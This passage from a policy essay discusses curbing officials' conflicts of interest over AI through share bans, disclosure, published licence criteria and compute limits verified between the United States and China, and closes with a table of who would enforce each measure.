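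A ban on trading would stop officials from buying shares before good news, but officials who kept their existing shares could still profit from their decisions. A ban on owning shares in individual companies would do more. Ahmed Tahoun and Laurence van Lent found that members of Congress with more money in financial firms were more likely to vote for the 2008 bank bailout. This correlation doesn't show that the investments influenced the votes, since people who trust banks may be more likely both to buy their shares and to want to save them.

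Even an official who owned only index funds would have a stake in AI, since Nvidia alone made up about 8 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in late 2025. A strict ban might also keep capable people out of government, though the law lets many officials postpone capital gains tax on investments they have to sell.

In July 2025, a Senate committee approved a ban on members of Congress and future presidents owning or trading shares, but the ban exempted Trump. In 2026, a Senate committee working on a cryptocurrency bill rejected a Democratic amendment to bar senior officials from crypto businesses. Such a crypto ban would directly address the World Liberty conflict, but unless it also covered close relatives, an official could avoid it by transferring the business to an adult child.

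Disclosure rules are easier to pass, and some already exist. Presidents must report share trades within 45 days. Those reports would be easier for outsiders to check if they gave exact amounts. But disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers who were paid for high estimates exaggerated more when they had to reveal the payment.

Congress may also find it harder to investigate. On 20 November 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House "immediately" if Congress asks about their work or communications with the executive branch, according to Crowell & Moring. The order gives officials advance warning of an inquiry and may make contractors reluctant to cooperate.

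### Published criteria for licences and contracts

If an agency publishes its criteria before companies apply, an official who wants to favour a friend has to bend a rule that everyone can see. A 2020 study of about 3.5 million European government contracts by Monika Bauhr and colleagues found that publishing more information before bidding was associated with fewer contracts that attracted only one bidder, a common warning sign of corruption. Publishing information after the award made little difference.

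Strict criteria can also prevent good decisions. Decio Coviello, Andrea Guglielmo and Giancarlo Spagnolo found in 2018 that Italian officials with more discretion over who could bid chose the same firms more often, but that the projects turned out no worse. For chips, officials also have to consider secret intelligence about buyers, and a smuggler could design a shell company to meet published criteria.

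A workable compromise would be for governments to publish the main criteria and give written reasons for every exception. The United States is far from doing this. Its export law generally keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders cannot compare approval rates for firms with and without political ties. The July 2026 rule for the United Arab Emirates named the favoured companies instead of setting a test open to any company.

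### Checking a limit between the United States and China

Each government could trust a limit on training only if it knew how many advanced chips the other had, where they were and what they were computing. Satellite images, electricity use and chipmakers' sales records can already reveal many large data centres. Chips can also help confirm their own location, and Nvidia developed optional software for this in 2025. But the Chinese government is wary of such features, and in July 2025 it summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied.

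Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check what chips are computing. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat parts of the run to see whether they got the same fingerprints. They could work in a secure facility, so the developer would not have to hand its model to a foreign government.

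Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 percent of a country's declared chips had taken part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This holds whether the country has 100,000 chips or 10 million.

Undeclared chips are a bigger problem because inspectors cannot sample them. Smugglers may have brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. If these were all H100s working together at 40 percent of their top speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. They would need roughly 200 megawatts, which would be hard to hide at one site but easier across ten.

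A limit on training compute would also weaken over time as developers found more efficient methods. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a limit of 10²⁶ operations was set, developers could stay within it and train a model that would originally have needed eight times as many. Reinforcement learning can also be mistaken for ordinary service to customers, because it makes models generate huge numbers of answers.

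No two countries yet use these methods to enforce a limit on AI training, and the dialogue between the United States and China has not produced such a limit. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

### Who would enforce these measures?

| Measure | Likely enforcer | Pressure on the enforcer |
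|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The companies and the auditors they choose | Companies want to keep up, and auditors want to be hired again |
| Common rule on research | A federal regulator | The president may want faster growth, and the regulator would rely on companies' data |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, or a regulator if the law required them | Voluntary evaluators depend on the companies for access |
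| Antitrust law | The Justice Department, the FTC, states and private plaintiffs | The White House can press the federal agencies, and a rival may sue for its own advantage |
| Ethics rules | The Office of Government Ethics and the Justice Department | The president can dismiss the people in charge |
| Published criteria | Courts, inspectors general and Congress | Judges have secure posts, but inspectors general do not, and members of Congress need donors |
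| Limit between states | The two governments | Both want to stay ahead, and neither answers to a higher authority |

Enforcers do face political pressure. In early 2025, Trump dismissed the director of the Office of Government Ethics and more than a dozen inspectors general. Rules that others can enforce in court are therefore more robust. Losing bidders can already challenge federal contracts, but export law shields most licensing decisions from ordinary court review. If Congress changed that, a company that was refused a licence could make the government explain why a better-connected applicant had received one, though judges would probably still defer to officials on national security.
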